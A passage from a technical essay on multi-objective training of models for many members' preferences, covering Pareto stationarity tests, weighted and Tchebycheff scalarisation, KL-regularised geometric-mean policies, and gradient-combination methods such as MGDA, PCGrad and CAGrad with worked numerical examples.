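Despite this error, Singh and colleagues are right that stationarity is necessary for efficiency, as the argument with g shows. But their paper introduces C-Pareto stationarity as a way to check whether a model is C-Pareto optimal, and for a neural network the check can only show that a model is not optimal.

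### Gains that cost nobody anything

Even when the losses are convex, a point with a zero average gradient can be inefficient. Suppose A's loss is x² and B's is (y−1)². At (0, 0), A's loss and gradient are both zero, while B has a loss of 1 and a gradient of (0, −2). Putting all the weight on A gives a zero average, so the point is Pareto stationary. It is also weakly efficient, because A's loss can't be reduced. But moving to (0, 1) would reduce B's loss to zero without changing A's.

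At (0, 0), the equal average of the gradients is ½(0, 0) + ½(0, −2) = (0, −1). This is not zero, so training on it continues to (0, 1). Training with any other fixed positive weights would also get there. A method that chooses its weights to make the average as short as possible stops at (0, 0).

With more members, there can be many such points. Hu and Yu give an example with four parameters and the losses w₀² + w₁², w₀² + w₂² and w₀² + w₃². Only the origin is efficient, but a point is stationary whenever w₀ and any one of the other three parameters are zero. At the stationary point (0, 0, 5, 5), one member has a loss of zero and the other two have losses of 25. The average of the three gradients with fixed, equal weights is zero only at the origin.

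The example is realistic because developers often give each user or task some parameters of its own. One of Hu and Yu's experiments has four clients, each with a private network that feeds into a shared one. If one client's gradient is zero, the whole system counts as Pareto stationary, however poorly the other three private networks perform.

To fix this, they propose a stricter test called refined Pareto stationarity. It divides the parameters into blocks and, for each block, uses only the members whose losses depend on it. A point passes if, for every block, some weighting of those members makes the block's averaged gradient zero. The weights may differ between blocks. With the losses x² and (y−1)², x and y form separate blocks, and only B's loss depends on y. The y block therefore passes only at y = 1, so the test rejects (0, 0).

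If each block of parameters can use its own weights, a point can pass the zero-average test without being Pareto stationary. Calderón, Ascona and colleagues (2026), in *A block coordinate descent method for nonconvex multiobjective optimization under Hölder continuity*, give an example with losses x₁ + ½‖x‖² and x₂ + ½‖x‖². At the origin the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each coordinate is a block, the origin passes the test, because each coordinate can put all its weight on the loss whose gradient is zero in that coordinate. But the origin isn't Pareto stationary, since lowering both coordinates together improves both losses. Changing only one coordinate always makes at least one loss worse. Calderón and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can reach stationarity if it changes one block at a time and never lets any loss rise.

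Hu and Yu avoid this problem by drawing a graph that links each loss to the parameters it depends on. They merge the parameters on any closed loop into one block and repeat until no loops are left. In the last example, both losses depend on both coordinates, so the coordinates merge. With blocks built this way, every efficient point passes the refined test, and every point that passes is Pareto stationary in the ordinary sense. If each loss is strictly convex in the parameters it uses, every point that passes is also fully efficient.

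In one experiment, four parties predicted house prices with linear models, each using some of the same features. Hu and Yu first ran a method designed to reach only ordinary stationarity, then ran a version that uses the blocks, starting from the first method's result. The second stage improved the solution in 18 of 20 trials.

The refined test helps only when the losses depend on different parameters. In random problems with 100 losses and 100 parameters, all the parameters stayed separate when each loss depended on about 1.5% of them, but formed a single block at 7%. When several reward models score the output of one language model, every objective normally depends on nearly all the parameters, so the refined test is the same as the ordinary one. It also can't help at x = −1 in the earlier example, which has only one parameter.

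### Members with no weight

In the example with x² and (y−1)², stationarity allowed all the weight to go to A. A developer can cause the same problem by training with a Q that omits some members. A zero average then provides no evidence about those members, even if every loss is convex.

A theorem in the alignment paper *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) fails in this case. The paper studies systems that allocate scarce resources, such as outreach calls to patients. The aim is to increase the usefulness U of the allocation and to reduce C, the gap between the mix of people served and the mix that the programme's managers want. The theorem says that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises λU − (1−λ)C for some λ from 0 to 1 inclusive. At λ = 1, C has no weight, so if two policies tie for the highest usefulness, both maximise the sum, even if one has a gap of 3 and the other a gap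 of 1. The policy with the larger gap is not Pareto optimal. If 0 and 1 are excluded, every policy that maximises the sum is Pareto optimal. This holds without convexity, because the theorem is about policies that maximise the sum, not points where its gradient is zero.

With a continuous range of members, the neglected group can be a whole stretch of the scale. Suppose λ runs from 0 to 1 and member λ has the loss

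f_λ = x² + max(0, λ − 0.9) y²

so only the members above 0.9 care about y. If Q covers only the values from 0 to 0.9, the average at (0, 1) is zero, although the members above 0.9 could all gain at nobody's expense. A uniform Q over the whole scale gives an average of (0, 0.01), which is not zero but is very small. The member at λ = 1 has a gradient of (0, 0.2), twenty times as long.

### A non-zero average at an efficient point

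The average gradient can also be non-zero at an efficient point, so a non-zero average doesn't show that further training could benefit everyone. In the running example, with losses (x−1)² + y² for A and (x+1)² + y² for B, the point (0.5, 0) is efficient. The gradients there are (−1, 0) and (3, 0), and their equal average is (1, 0). Training with equal weights therefore moves on to (0, 0), which helps B at A's expense without removing any inefficiency. A's loss rises from 0.25 to 1, and B's falls from 2.25 to 1.

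Weights of ¾ on A and ¼ on B do give zero at (0.5, 0). With two members there is a formula for the weight on A that makes the average shortest:

q = (v_B − v_A)·v_B / ‖v_B − v_A‖²

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. Here it gives 12/16 = ¾.

A non-zero fixed average shows only that its own weighted loss could fall further. A positive γ proves more, because if even the shortest average is not zero, then some step improves every member. The two measures disagree in both directions:

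| Losses of A and B | Point | Equal average | γ | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x−1)² + y² and (x+1)² + y² | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | no |
| (x−1)² + y² and (x+1)² + y² | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | yes |
| x² and (y−1)² | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 | no, only weakly |
| f and 2f | x = −1 | 0 | 0 | no |

In both the second and third rows, the equal average has length 1 and γ is zero, so these two numbers alone cannot show that the point in the second row is efficient and the point in the third is not. The equal average wrongly indicates inefficiency in the second row, and γ fails to detect it in the third.

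### How small is small enough

Real training runs stop when a gradient is short enough or the budget runs out, so γ is rarely exactly zero. For convex losses, Sampaio shows what a small value guarantees. Let u be the largest amount by which some other point could improve every member at once. If R is the distance from the current point to the furthest minimiser of any weighted sum of the losses, then

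u ≤ Rγ

If every loss also curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, then u ≤ γ²/(2μ). In the running example, μ is 2, and at (0, 1) γ is also 2, so the bound is 1. Moving to (0, 0) improves both losses by exactly that amount.

The bound limits only the gain that every member can make at once, and one member may be able to gain far more. If B's loss in the third row of the table were (y−100)², B could gain 10,000 without making any other member worse off, and γ would still be zero. γ is never larger than the shortest of the local gradients, because Q can put all its weight on that member. A single reward that the model has nearly maximized is therefore enough to make γ small, however large the other gradients are.

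Like any gradient, γ depends on the units of the losses, so a threshold such as 0.001 means little by itself. The value of γ also depends on the norm. Calderón and colleagues measure a vector by its largest entry instead of its length, which turns the search for the best weights into a linear programme. For a model with n parameters, the two versions of γ can differ by a factor of up to √n, which is about 32,000 for a billion parameters.

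Convergence theorems in this field are often about γ. Hu and colleagues prove that for a wide class of methods, the smallest γ reached in T steps falls at least as fast as 1/√T. According to Sampaio, no method that uses only losses and gradients can guarantee a faster rate without convexity, so halving the threshold for γ can take four times as many steps. Neither result concerns efficiency, and a run that heads straight for x = −1 still satisfies the guarantee.

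### Noise and samples

Developers estimate gradients from small batches of data, so each local gradient is noisy. If the weights are fixed, the errors in the average cancel over many batches. Choosing the weights for each batch can go wrong because the weights then depend on the noise. Suppose there is one parameter, and each of two members independently has a measured gradient of 3 or −1 with equal probability. Both true gradients are 1, so the true γ is 1 and everyone would gain from lowering the parameter. But in half of all batches the two measurements have opposite signs, which makes γ for that batch exactly zero.

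*On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond* contains an example in which this pulls training away from the efficient points. The true losses are (x+3)² + y² + 8 and (x−3)² + y² + 8, so the efficient points all have y = 0. Each batch instead uses one of two shifted versions of each loss, which are correct on average. At (0, 0), the method that uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients in each batch moves towards larger y on average. Its expected step is zero at about y = 0.55, where both losses are about 0.3 higher than at y = 0. Two other adaptive methods also settle away from the efficient points. Equal fixed weights lead to (0, 0) on average.

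Larger batches reduce the noise, but the training data are themselves a sample. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) distinguishes stationarity for the expected losses from stationarity for the losses on a finite dataset, and analyses the latter. A network that has memorised its training examples can have a near-zero gradient for every member on those examples and still have plenty of room to improve for all members on new examples.

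With a continuous range of preferences, developers also have to sample λ. If some weights make the average gradient zero over the sampled members, the point is Pareto stationary for the whole range too, because unsampled members can be given zero weight. But the sample may leave out the members who could gain. In the example where only members above 0.9 care about y, ten values of λ drawn uniformly all fall at or below 0.9 about 35% of the time. The sampled average at (0, 1) is then exactly zero, and it stays zero if y changes. If developers draw new values at every step, a long run is very unlikely to miss those members every time, but a final check on ten values still has about a 35% chance of missing them.

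## Which efficient outcomes a weighted average can reach

A developer who trains on a fixed average chooses the preference distribution Q and gets a result that minimises the weighted loss. Ideally, every efficient result could be reached with some choice of Q. Whether this is possible depends on the shape of the set of attainable results. To keep this question separate from the last one, we assume that training always finds the global minimum.

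### Convex sets of results

With or without convexity, any global minimiser of a weighted sum is efficient if all the weights are positive, because a point that dominated it would have a smaller sum.

The converse needs convexity. Collect the loss vectors of all available parameter settings into a set F, and suppose F is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let ℓ be a weakly efficient vector in F. Subtract ℓ from every vector in F, and call the result F − ℓ. No vector in F − ℓ has only negative entries, because that would be an improvement for everyone. So F − ℓ doesn't overlap with N, the set of all vectors whose entries are all negative. Both sets are convex, and a flat surface can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. In symbols, there is a non-zero vector w with

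w·(ℓ′ − ℓ) ≥ 0 for every ℓ′ in F, and w·n ≤ 0 for every n in N

The second condition rules out negative entries in w, because if w₁ were negative, a vector n with a very negative first entry would make w·n positive. Dividing w by the sum of its entries therefore gives a preference distribution, and the first condition means that ℓ minimises the weighted loss under that distribution.

This argument still works when F is not convex, as long as each member's loss is convex. The setting halfway between two others then gives each member a loss no higher than the average of that member's losses at the two. F therefore becomes convex once we add every vector that is worse than an attainable one, and adding these vectors doesn't change which ones are efficient.

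The theorem allows some weights to be zero, and reaching points at the edges of the front may require this. In the running example, with losses (x−1)² + y² and (x+1)² + y², a weight of q on A gives the point (2q−1, 0). A's favourite point, (1, 0), is efficient, but reaching it requires q = 1, which leaves B with zero weight. A weight of 1% on B moves the result to x = 0.98.

Zero weights are never necessary if F is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves this with linear programming. If ℓ is efficient, it is the only attainable vector ℓ′ that satisfies ℓ′_i ≤ ℓ_i for every i, so it minimises Σℓ′_i under those constraints. By linear-programming duality, there are multipliers p_i ≥ 0 for which ℓ also minimises Σ(1 + p_i)ℓ′_i over the whole polytope, and every weight in that sum is at least 1.

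### An efficient policy that no weights select

Suppose a developer has only three policies, measured by reward, so higher is better. The first policy is worth 10 to A and 0 to B, the second is worth 0 to A and 10 to B, and the third is worth 4 to each. The third is efficient, because switching to either of the others would leave A or B with nothing.

With a weight of q on A, the three policies score 10q, 10(1−q) and 4. The larger of the first two scores is always at least 5, so the third policy never has the highest weighted average, even though someone who cares most about the worse-off person would choose it.

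If the system may randomise, it can flip a fair coin between the first two policies. Each person's expected reward is then 5, so the coin flip dominates the third policy. More generally, lotteries make the set of expected rewards convex, so by the theorem, any option that no weights select is worse for everyone than some lottery over the available options. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that developers therefore need the full Pareto front only if policies must be deterministic and the rule for choosing among them isn't linear. Otherwise, the policies that are best for some set of weights are enough.

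Whether the lottery is better depends on when the coin is flipped. If the system flips it for each of a thousand requests, both people average close to 5 per request. If the developer flips it once before release, one person gets 10 every time and the other gets nothing. Expected reward is the same in both cases, but I doubt many people would consider the second better than (4, 4).

Rescaling the losses can also change which efficient outcomes a weighted average can reach. If we replace each loss f in the running example with 1 − e^(−f), nobody's ranking of the outcomes changes, so the efficient points are still those with y = 0 and x between −1 and 1. But equal weights now lead to x ≈ 0.96 or x ≈ −0.96, and unequal weights lead even closer to one person's favourite. No weights select anything in between, including the even compromise at x = 0. On the new scale, a coin flip between x = 1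 and x = −1 gives each person an expected loss of 0.49, which is better than the 0.63 they get at x = 0. On the original scale, the same coin flip gives each person an expected loss of 2, which is worse than the 1 they get at x = 0. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, ran 100 trials with random weights on a synthetic problem whose front bends the same way, and the weighted sum could not trace the front.

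### When every stochastic policy is available

A Markov decision process is a standard model of acting in steps. In each state the policy picks an action, which earns rewards and leads to a new state with some probability. For a language model, the state can be the text so far and the action the next token. The return is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted.

Let μ(s, a) be the discounted frequency with which a policy takes action a in state s. The return to member i is then

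Σ μ(s, a) r_i(s, a)

All the members share the same μ, so the vector of their returns is a linear function of it. With finitely many states and actions, the possible frequencies μ form a polytope, and so do the attainable return vectors. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) both prove versions of this result. If every stochastic policy is available, each efficient policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of the members' returns in which all the weights are positive.

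A language model can mix two policies without an explicit coin. Suppose models A and B assign probabilities π_A(h) and π_B(h) to the text h written so far. A single policy that gives the next token a the probability

[π_A(h) π_A(a|h) + π_B(h) π_B(a|h)] / [π_A(h) + π_B(h)]

produces exactly the same responses, equally often, as choosing one of the models by a fair coin flip and letting it write the whole response. Once the text looks much more like A's writing than B's, the policy mostly follows A.

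This result assumes that the members disagree only about rewards. If they also disagree about the transition probabilities, meaning what the actions will do, the returns of policies without memory may not form a convex set. Allowing policies with memory restores convexity, but *Robust Markov Decision Processes* reports that maximising an equal average for just two members is then NP-hard.

Even with shared transitions, weights can be a poor way to choose a particular outcome. In the three-policy example with randomisation, (5, 5) maximises the equally weighted sum, but so does every other lottery between the first two policies, including (10, 0). A weight of 0.501 on A makes (10, 0) the only optimum, while a weight of 0.499 makes (0, 10) the only optimum. Qiu and colleagues therefore distinguish between covering the front and controlling where on it the result lies. With three or more objectives,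 Li and colleagues point out that sampled weights are very unlikely to identify the lower-dimensional faces of the front. Their algorithm instead moves from one corner to the next, using the fact that neighbouring corners almost always correspond to deterministic policies that differ in only one state.

### What a KL penalty changes

In RLHF, each member's objective usually includes the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a single prompt, member λ wants to maximise

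J_λ(π) = E_{y∼π}[r_λ(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

If β and π_ref are the same for everyone, averaging over Q changes only the reward, which becomes r̄(y) = E_{λ∼Q}[r_λ(y)]. To find the best policy for this average, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r̄(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r̄(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the averaged objective leaves

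J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) contains this derivation for a single reward. Z has to be finite, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that it always is if the reward is bounded above.

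The same formula gives each member's own optimal policy, π_λ, which is proportional to π_ref exp(r_λ/β). Averaging the logarithms of these policies under Q gives log π_ref + r̄/β plus a constant, and therefore

π\*(y) ∝ exp(E_{λ∼Q}[log π_λ(y)])

With finitely many members, this is the geometric mean of the members' own optimal policies weighted by Q, π₁^q₁ × … × π_m^q_m, scaled to sum to 1. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this relationship to combine separately trained models without further training.

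The penalty also removes the problem with ties. Each J_λ equals a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π_λ), so each member's loss is strictly convex in π. Every Q then gives exactly one policy, and that policy is efficient even if some weights are zero. With finitely many members, the theorem on convex losses also implies that every efficient policy comes from some Q, so the geometric means are the only efficient policies. An identity in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) implies that the compromise is the policy with the smallest weighted average KL divergence from the members' own policies.

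Efficiency here refers to the penalised objectives, not the raw rewards. The raw rewards could usually all be higher, because the penalty keeps some probability on responses that everyone rates poorly.

β sets how steeply the result depends on the weights. In the three-policy example, with a reference model that chooses evenly, β = 1 and equal weights, the system picks each of the first two policies 42% of the time and the third 16% of the time. Raising A's weight to 0.51 changes the first two figures to about 46% and 38%. With β = 0.1, the same change in weight splits the choice between the first two policies 88% to 12%.

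### Responses that one member's policy makes unlikely

A geometric mean treats rare responses very differently from a coin flip. Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt, and A and B have equal weight:

| Response | A's policy | B's policy | Geometric mean | Coin flip between policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 90% | 0.01% | 8% | 45% |
| B's favourite | 0.01% | 90% | 8% | 45% |
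| Compromise | 9.99% | 9.99% | 84% | 10% |

Each person's policy almost rules out the other's favourite, so the geometric mean makes both favourites rare. The most common response becomes the compromise, which neither policy chose often. With β = 1 and an even reference model, these policies correspond to rewards of about 9.1 for a person's own favourite, 6.9 for the compromise and 0 for the other favourite. The compromise is most common because its average reward, 6.9, is well above the 4.55 of either favourite. The (4, 4) policy was below the average of the extremes, so the geometric mean made it less likely than either extreme.

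Averaging gives each member a soft veto whose strength depends on the member's weight q. If a member's policy makes a response a million times less likely, the combined policy makes it 1,000,000^q times less likely, before rescaling. That factor is 1,000 for q = ½ but only about 1.15 for q = 0.01. So if one member in a hundred strongly objects to a dangerous reply and the others are indifferent, the objection barely changes the combined policy. A member can rule out a response completely only by having positive weight and giving the response a probability of exactly zero, which can't happen with finite rewards unless the reference model already gives it zero.

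### Networks can't represent every policy

These guarantees apply to policies, but developers adjust network parameters. Any two policies can be mixed to make a third, but a network of fixed size may not be able to represent the mixture. Averaging the parameters of two networks also doesn't average their policies. Shi and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for a weighted reward may not be reachable by interpolating the parameters of models trained on the separate rewards.

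Their own method instead multiplies the models' next-token probabilities, each raised to its chosen weight, and picks the highest-scoring token. With equal weights on three objectives for an assistant, it achieved 12.8% more overall reward than merging parameters. It only approximates the formula above, which applies to whole responses. In the trade-off between harmlessness and humour, it did worse than training a new model on the weighted reward.

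A network's limited capacity can put dents in the set of attainable results, and a weighted sum cannot reach efficient points inside a dent. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) worked out when this happens in a simple case, a two-layer linear network for k prediction tasks with the same inputs. The first layer computes q numbers that all the tasks share, and each task has its own second layer, which turns those numbers into a prediction.

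If q is at least k, every task can reach its best possible loss at once, so the front is a single point, and any positive weights lead to it. If q is smaller, choosing the shared numbers to suit one task can raise another's loss. With q = 1, the network has a single shared direction, given by a unit vector s, and task i's loss falls by (ŷ_i·s)², where ŷ_i is the vector of the best linear predictions for that task. The term is squared because each task's second layer can reverse the sign of the shared number. As a result, the attainable set consists of 2^(k−1) curved surfaces, one for each pattern of signs (a pattern and its exact reverse count as one). These surfaces can form a valley where they meet, and Hu and colleagues give a three-task example in which the balanced efficient point lies at the bottom of one.

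For q = 1, they prove that weighted sums reach the whole front if the developer can flip the signs of some tasks' predictions so that no pair of tasks is negatively correlated. This condition is also necessary under two technical assumptions about the shape of the front, and for three tasks it is necessary without them. The condition fails, for example, if tasks 1 and 2 are positively correlated, as are 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 are negatively correlated. Flipping one of the three tasks changes the sign of two correlations, so the number of negative ones stays odd. For k tasks with randomly drawn predictions, the probability of meeting the condition is 2^(−O(k²)), which shrinks very quickly as k grows. A similar condition applies when q = k − 1.

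Hu and colleagues tested this on data from a robot arm, predicting three of its torques with q = 1. They fitted 100,000 models with random weights, and the results clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where a model does well on one or two tasks at the expense of the rest. Two methods that choose new weights at every step reached balanced points in the middle.

As a remedy, they propose training two networks and choosing between them at random for each input. This makes the attainable set convex, so weighted sums can reach every point on the new front. However, their losses are squared errors, for which averaging the two networks' predictions is never worse than choosing one at random.

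The proofs cover only linear networks with q = 1 or q = k − 1, so they don't determine how large the dents are in a modern language model. The later theorems on Markov decision processes don't determine this either, because they assume that every policy is available. In Hu and colleagues' set-up, each task gets its own output, so a wide enough network removes the conflict entirely. When two people want different replies to the same prompt, a larger model doesn't remove their disagreement, but it can bring the results closer to the convex set that unrestricted policies would give.

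### Minimising the worst weighted loss

The standard way to reach efficient points inside a dent is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted loss instead of the sum:

max over i of w_i (f_i(θ) − z_i)

Here z_i is a number slightly below the best loss that member i could get, so f_i − z_i measures member i's shortfall from its ideal. In the three-policy example, ignoring the small margin in z_i, the shortfalls are (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). With equal weights, the third policy wins because its largest weighted shortfall is the smallest of the three. It also wins for any weight on A between 0.375 and 0.625.

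Minimizing the largest weighted shortfall can reach every efficient point, whatever the shape of the attainable set. If each w_i is proportional to 1/(f_i − z_i) at a given efficient point, all the weighted shortfalls there are equal. Any point with a smaller maximum would then have a smaller shortfall for every member and would dominate the efficient point, which is impossible. The margin in z_i ensures that no shortfall is zero, so these weights are finite.

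The rule also gives finer control when the system may randomise. If the lottery includes only the first two policies, a weight of w on A makes the system choose A's favourite with probability w. A weighted sum would switch from never choosing A's favourite to always choosing it as w passes ½.

The result may be only weakly efficient. If two policies have equally weighted shortfalls of (6, 6) and (6, 3), they tie under the rule, even though the second dominates the first. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* considers the closely related rule of maximising the lowest return, and proves that at least one of the tied solutions is efficient if the set of attainable returns is compact. The developer can find one by maximising the sum of the returns among the tied solutions.

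The developer also needs to know each member's best attainable loss, which may mean training a separate model for every member. And the maximum isn't smooth. Except at ties, its gradient comes entirely from the worst-off member, so the direction can change abruptly when a different member becomes the worst off. Qiu and colleagues deal with both problems by updating the main policy, the members' own best policies and a set of weights in turn. Their algorithms work only for stochastic policies, where a weighted sum can already reach every efficient result, so they give the developer more control over which efficient result is reached but don't add new ones. Qiu and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies as an open question.

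They also analyse a smooth version, which replaces the maximum with

μ log Σ exp(w_i (f_i − z_i)/μ)

The smooth rule's gradient is a weighted combination of the local gradients, with weights that shift towards whichever members are doing worst. If every w_i is positive, the minimiser is fully efficient, because lowering any one loss lowers the total. But the rule can only reach outcomes in the dent if μ is small enough. In the three-policy example with equal weights, it gives (4, 4) at μ = 1 but returns to one of the extremes at μ = 10.

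## Choosing the weights at each step so that no objective loses

Training with a fixed preference distribution minimises one weighted loss, but a step that lowers this loss can still raise an individual member's loss. At (0.9, 0.1) in the running example, an equally weighted step raises A's loss, even though a different step would lower both losses. The main alternative to a fixed distribution is to choose, at every step, the Q whose averaged gradient is shortest. Unless that gradient is zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction improves every member objective.

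### The minimum-norm algorithm

Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, gave the method its usual name. The underlying rule is older, and Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, cites a version from 1980. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient v_i of every member objective at the current parameters.
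2. Find the weights q_i, none negative and adding up to 1, that minimise ‖Σ q_i v_i‖².
3. Call the resulting average v. If it is zero, or short enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, replace θ with θ − ηv and repeat.

At (0.9, 0.1), the gradients are (−0.2, 0.2) for A and (3.8, 0.2) for B. The shortest weighted average puts 0.95 on A and 0.05 on B, which gives v = (0, 0.2). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.04, so both losses fall by about 0.04η.

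We have already seen, in the discussion of Pareto stationarity, that the shortest average always satisfies

v_λ·v ≥ ‖v‖² for every λ

This inequality determines how small the step must be. If no member's gradient changes faster than a rate L as the parameters move, then

f_λ(θ − ηv) ≤ f_λ(θ) − η(1 − ½Lη)‖v‖²

so any step size below 2/L lowers every loss. In the example L is 2, and with η = 0.1 the formula gives a fall of at least 0.0036. The actual fall is exactly that, as y goes from 0.1 to 0.08.

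### A continuum of preferences

The proof of the inequality doesn't depend on the number of members. Theorem 4.1 of Singh and colleagues applies the same rule to a continuous range of λ, choosing

Q_t ∈ argmin over Q of ‖E_{λ∼Q}[v_λ]‖

and stepping against the resulting average. According to the theorem, a suitable step size always produces a point that dominates the previous one. This needs an exception for v = 0, where the model doesn't move. With infinitely many members, a single step size must also work for all of them, and a shared bound L is enough to ensure this.

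To find Q_t in practice, Singh and colleagues draw values of λ from a candidate distribution, average the corresponding gradients, and look for the distribution that makes this average shortest. They then draw λ again from the chosen distribution to compute the step.

Sampling weakens the guarantee. Suppose a developer finds the shortest average gradient, v, over a grid of λ values. A member λ′ between grid points still gains if its gradient differs from that of some grid member by less than ‖v‖. As training approaches a stationary point, ‖v‖ shrinks, so the grid has to become finer to guarantee that every member gains.

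If the model doesn't receive λ as an input, the shortest weighted average of the gradients over Singh and colleagues' whole scale of caution can be computed exactly from just a few of them. With three hospitals, these are the gradients of the average loss over all three, the average loss over the worst two, and the loss at the worst one. The gradient for every other level of caution is a weighted average of two of these, so the shortest weighted average of the three is also the shortest over the whole scale. Similarly, d gradients are enough for d hospitals, provided that no two hospitals have equal losses. Singh and colleagues' own models do receive λ, so each level of caution has a different gradient and this shortcut isn't available.

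### Equal gains, and where they lead

For members with positive weight, the inequality is an equality. The average of v_λ·v under Q is ‖v‖², and no member's value is below ‖v‖², so no member with positive weight can have a value above it. The losses of two members therefore fall at the same rate while both have positive weight, and with small steps the difference between those losses stays constant.

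In the running example, B's loss minus A's is 4x, so x doesn't change when training starts with x between −1 and 1. Training from (0.9, 0.1) ends at (0.9, 0), where A's loss is 0.01 and B's is 3.61. Training from (−0.9, 0.1) ends at (−0.9, 0), with the losses reversed. If training starts with x greater than 1, all the weight goes to A and the run ends where A's loss is lowest.

The initial parameters therefore determine who does well, and nobody's stated preferences affect this. Singh and colleagues favour adaptive weights because a fixed Q commits the developer to a view about which preferences matter. But the adaptive rule still ends at one trade-off, which depends on the initial parameters. That might be defensible if everyone accepts the initial model as the status quo, but it is hard to defend if the initial parameters are random.

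This holds for any rule under which no step raises either loss, not only the minimum-norm rule. Under such a rule, a run from (0.9, 0.1) can end only at efficient points with x between about 0.86 and 0.90. A's loss is higher at the even compromise, (0, 0), than at the start, so a developer who wants to reach that point has to let A's loss rise.

Whether the gains are equal also depends on the units of the losses. If the developer multiplies B's loss by 10, the shortest average at (0.9, 0.1) becomes about (−0.01, 0.21). A's loss then falls by 0.044η, while B's falls by 0.0044η in its original units. Scaling up B's loss therefore gives B less influence under the minimum-norm rule, although it gave B more under a plain average.

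A more serious problem is that everyone's losses stop falling once one member's loss can't fall any further. This happened in the earlier example, where A's loss is x² and B's is (y−1)². Starting from (0.1, 0), A's loss is 0.01 and B's is 1. Both fall by 0.01, A's reaches zero, and training stops at about (0, 0.005) with B's loss still at 0.99.

### Other ways to combine the gradients

Other methods keep some protection against conflict but divide the gains differently. Hu and colleagues describe many of them in a common form. Let d be the direction that training steps against, so that member k's gain is v_k·d to first order. Several methods choose d to maximise a mean of these gains minus ½‖d‖². Using the arithmetic mean gives the plain average, and replacing the mean with the smallest gain gives the minimum-norm rule.

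The geometric mean gives Nash-MTL, which treats the members as parties to a bargain and maximises the product of their gains. With two members, it moves in the same direction as an equal average of their gradients scaled to unit length. The units of each loss don't matter, because multiplying a loss by 10 multiplies the product for every direction by 10 and leaves the best direction unchanged.

PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, edits the gradients before averaging them. If A's gradient has a negative dot product with B's, PCGrad removes the part of A's gradient that points against B's. It does the same for B's gradient, then averages the results. In the running example, B's gradient changes from (3.8, 0.2) to (2, 2), which has a dot product of zero with A's original gradient.

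With three or more members, removing one conflict can create another. Hu and colleagues give an example with the gradients (1, √3, 0.1), (−2, 0, 0.1) and (1, −√3, 0.1). If PCGrad handles the conflicts in the listed order, the first member's loss rises by about 0.47η, whereas using the plain average of the gradients, (0, 0, 0.1), would lower all three losses.

In *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, Quinton and Rey (2024) avoid this with a method called UPGrad. It replaces each gradient with the nearest vector that doesn't conflict with any member, then averages the replacements. With two members it is identical to PCGrad. Longer gradients still have more influence, so the choice of units affects how the members share the gains, but it never makes a member lose to first order.

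CAGrad starts from the plain average g and, among all directions within a distance c‖g‖ of it, picks the one that is best for the worst-served member. If c is at least 1, the options include not moving, so no member loses to first order. With a smaller c, a member can still lose. At (0.9, 0.1), for example, A avoids a loss only if c is above about 0.62.

A simpler method, DualProj, computes the plain average of the gradients and replaces it with the nearest direction that doesn't conflict with any objective. The table compares the methods at (0.9, 0.1), with every direction scaled to length 1 so that differences in step size don't affect the figures.

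| Method | Fall in A's loss per unit of distance | Fall in B's loss per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | −0.18 | 3.80 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | −0.04 | 3.19 |
| DualProj | 0 | 2.83 |
| PCGrad and UPGrad | 0.01 | 2.69 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.12 | 1.55 |
| Minimum norm | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A does better and B does worse further down the table. The minimum-norm rule maximizes the smaller of the two gains, which here means giving up nearly all of B's potential gain.

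A developer can bring stated preferences back into CAGrad or DualProj by replacing the equal average with an average under any chosen Q. With c below 1, CAGrad can stop only where that average gradient is zero, because anywhere else a step of zero is outside the allowed range. It therefore has the same stopping points as ordinary training on the weighted loss, but takes a route that harms the worst-served member less. With equal weights, it would lead from (0.9, 0.1) to (0, 0), so A would still end up much worse off.

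DualProj uses the stated weights only to choose among directions that don't raise any member's loss. From (0.9, 0.1), with equal weights and very small steps, it ends at about x = 0.86, the best result for B that doesn't raise A's loss. So a method can let the stated weights determine the final trade-off or guarantee that no member's loss rises, but in general it can't do both.

Some of these methods also keep making progress when one member has nothing left to gain. With losses x² and (y−1)², the gradients never conflict, so UPGrad simply averages them and continues to (0, 1), as does CAGrad with c below 1.

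### A shared guarantee

Researchers originally analysed these methods one at a time. Hu and colleagues prove a single result that covers many of them. It requires that d is a weighted average of the members' gradients, with non-negative weights q_k that add up to 1, and that d conflicts with none of them. Suppose also that no loss can fall below zero, and let F be the sum of the losses. Then

d·∇F = Σ d·v_k ≥ Σ q_k d·v_k = ‖d‖²

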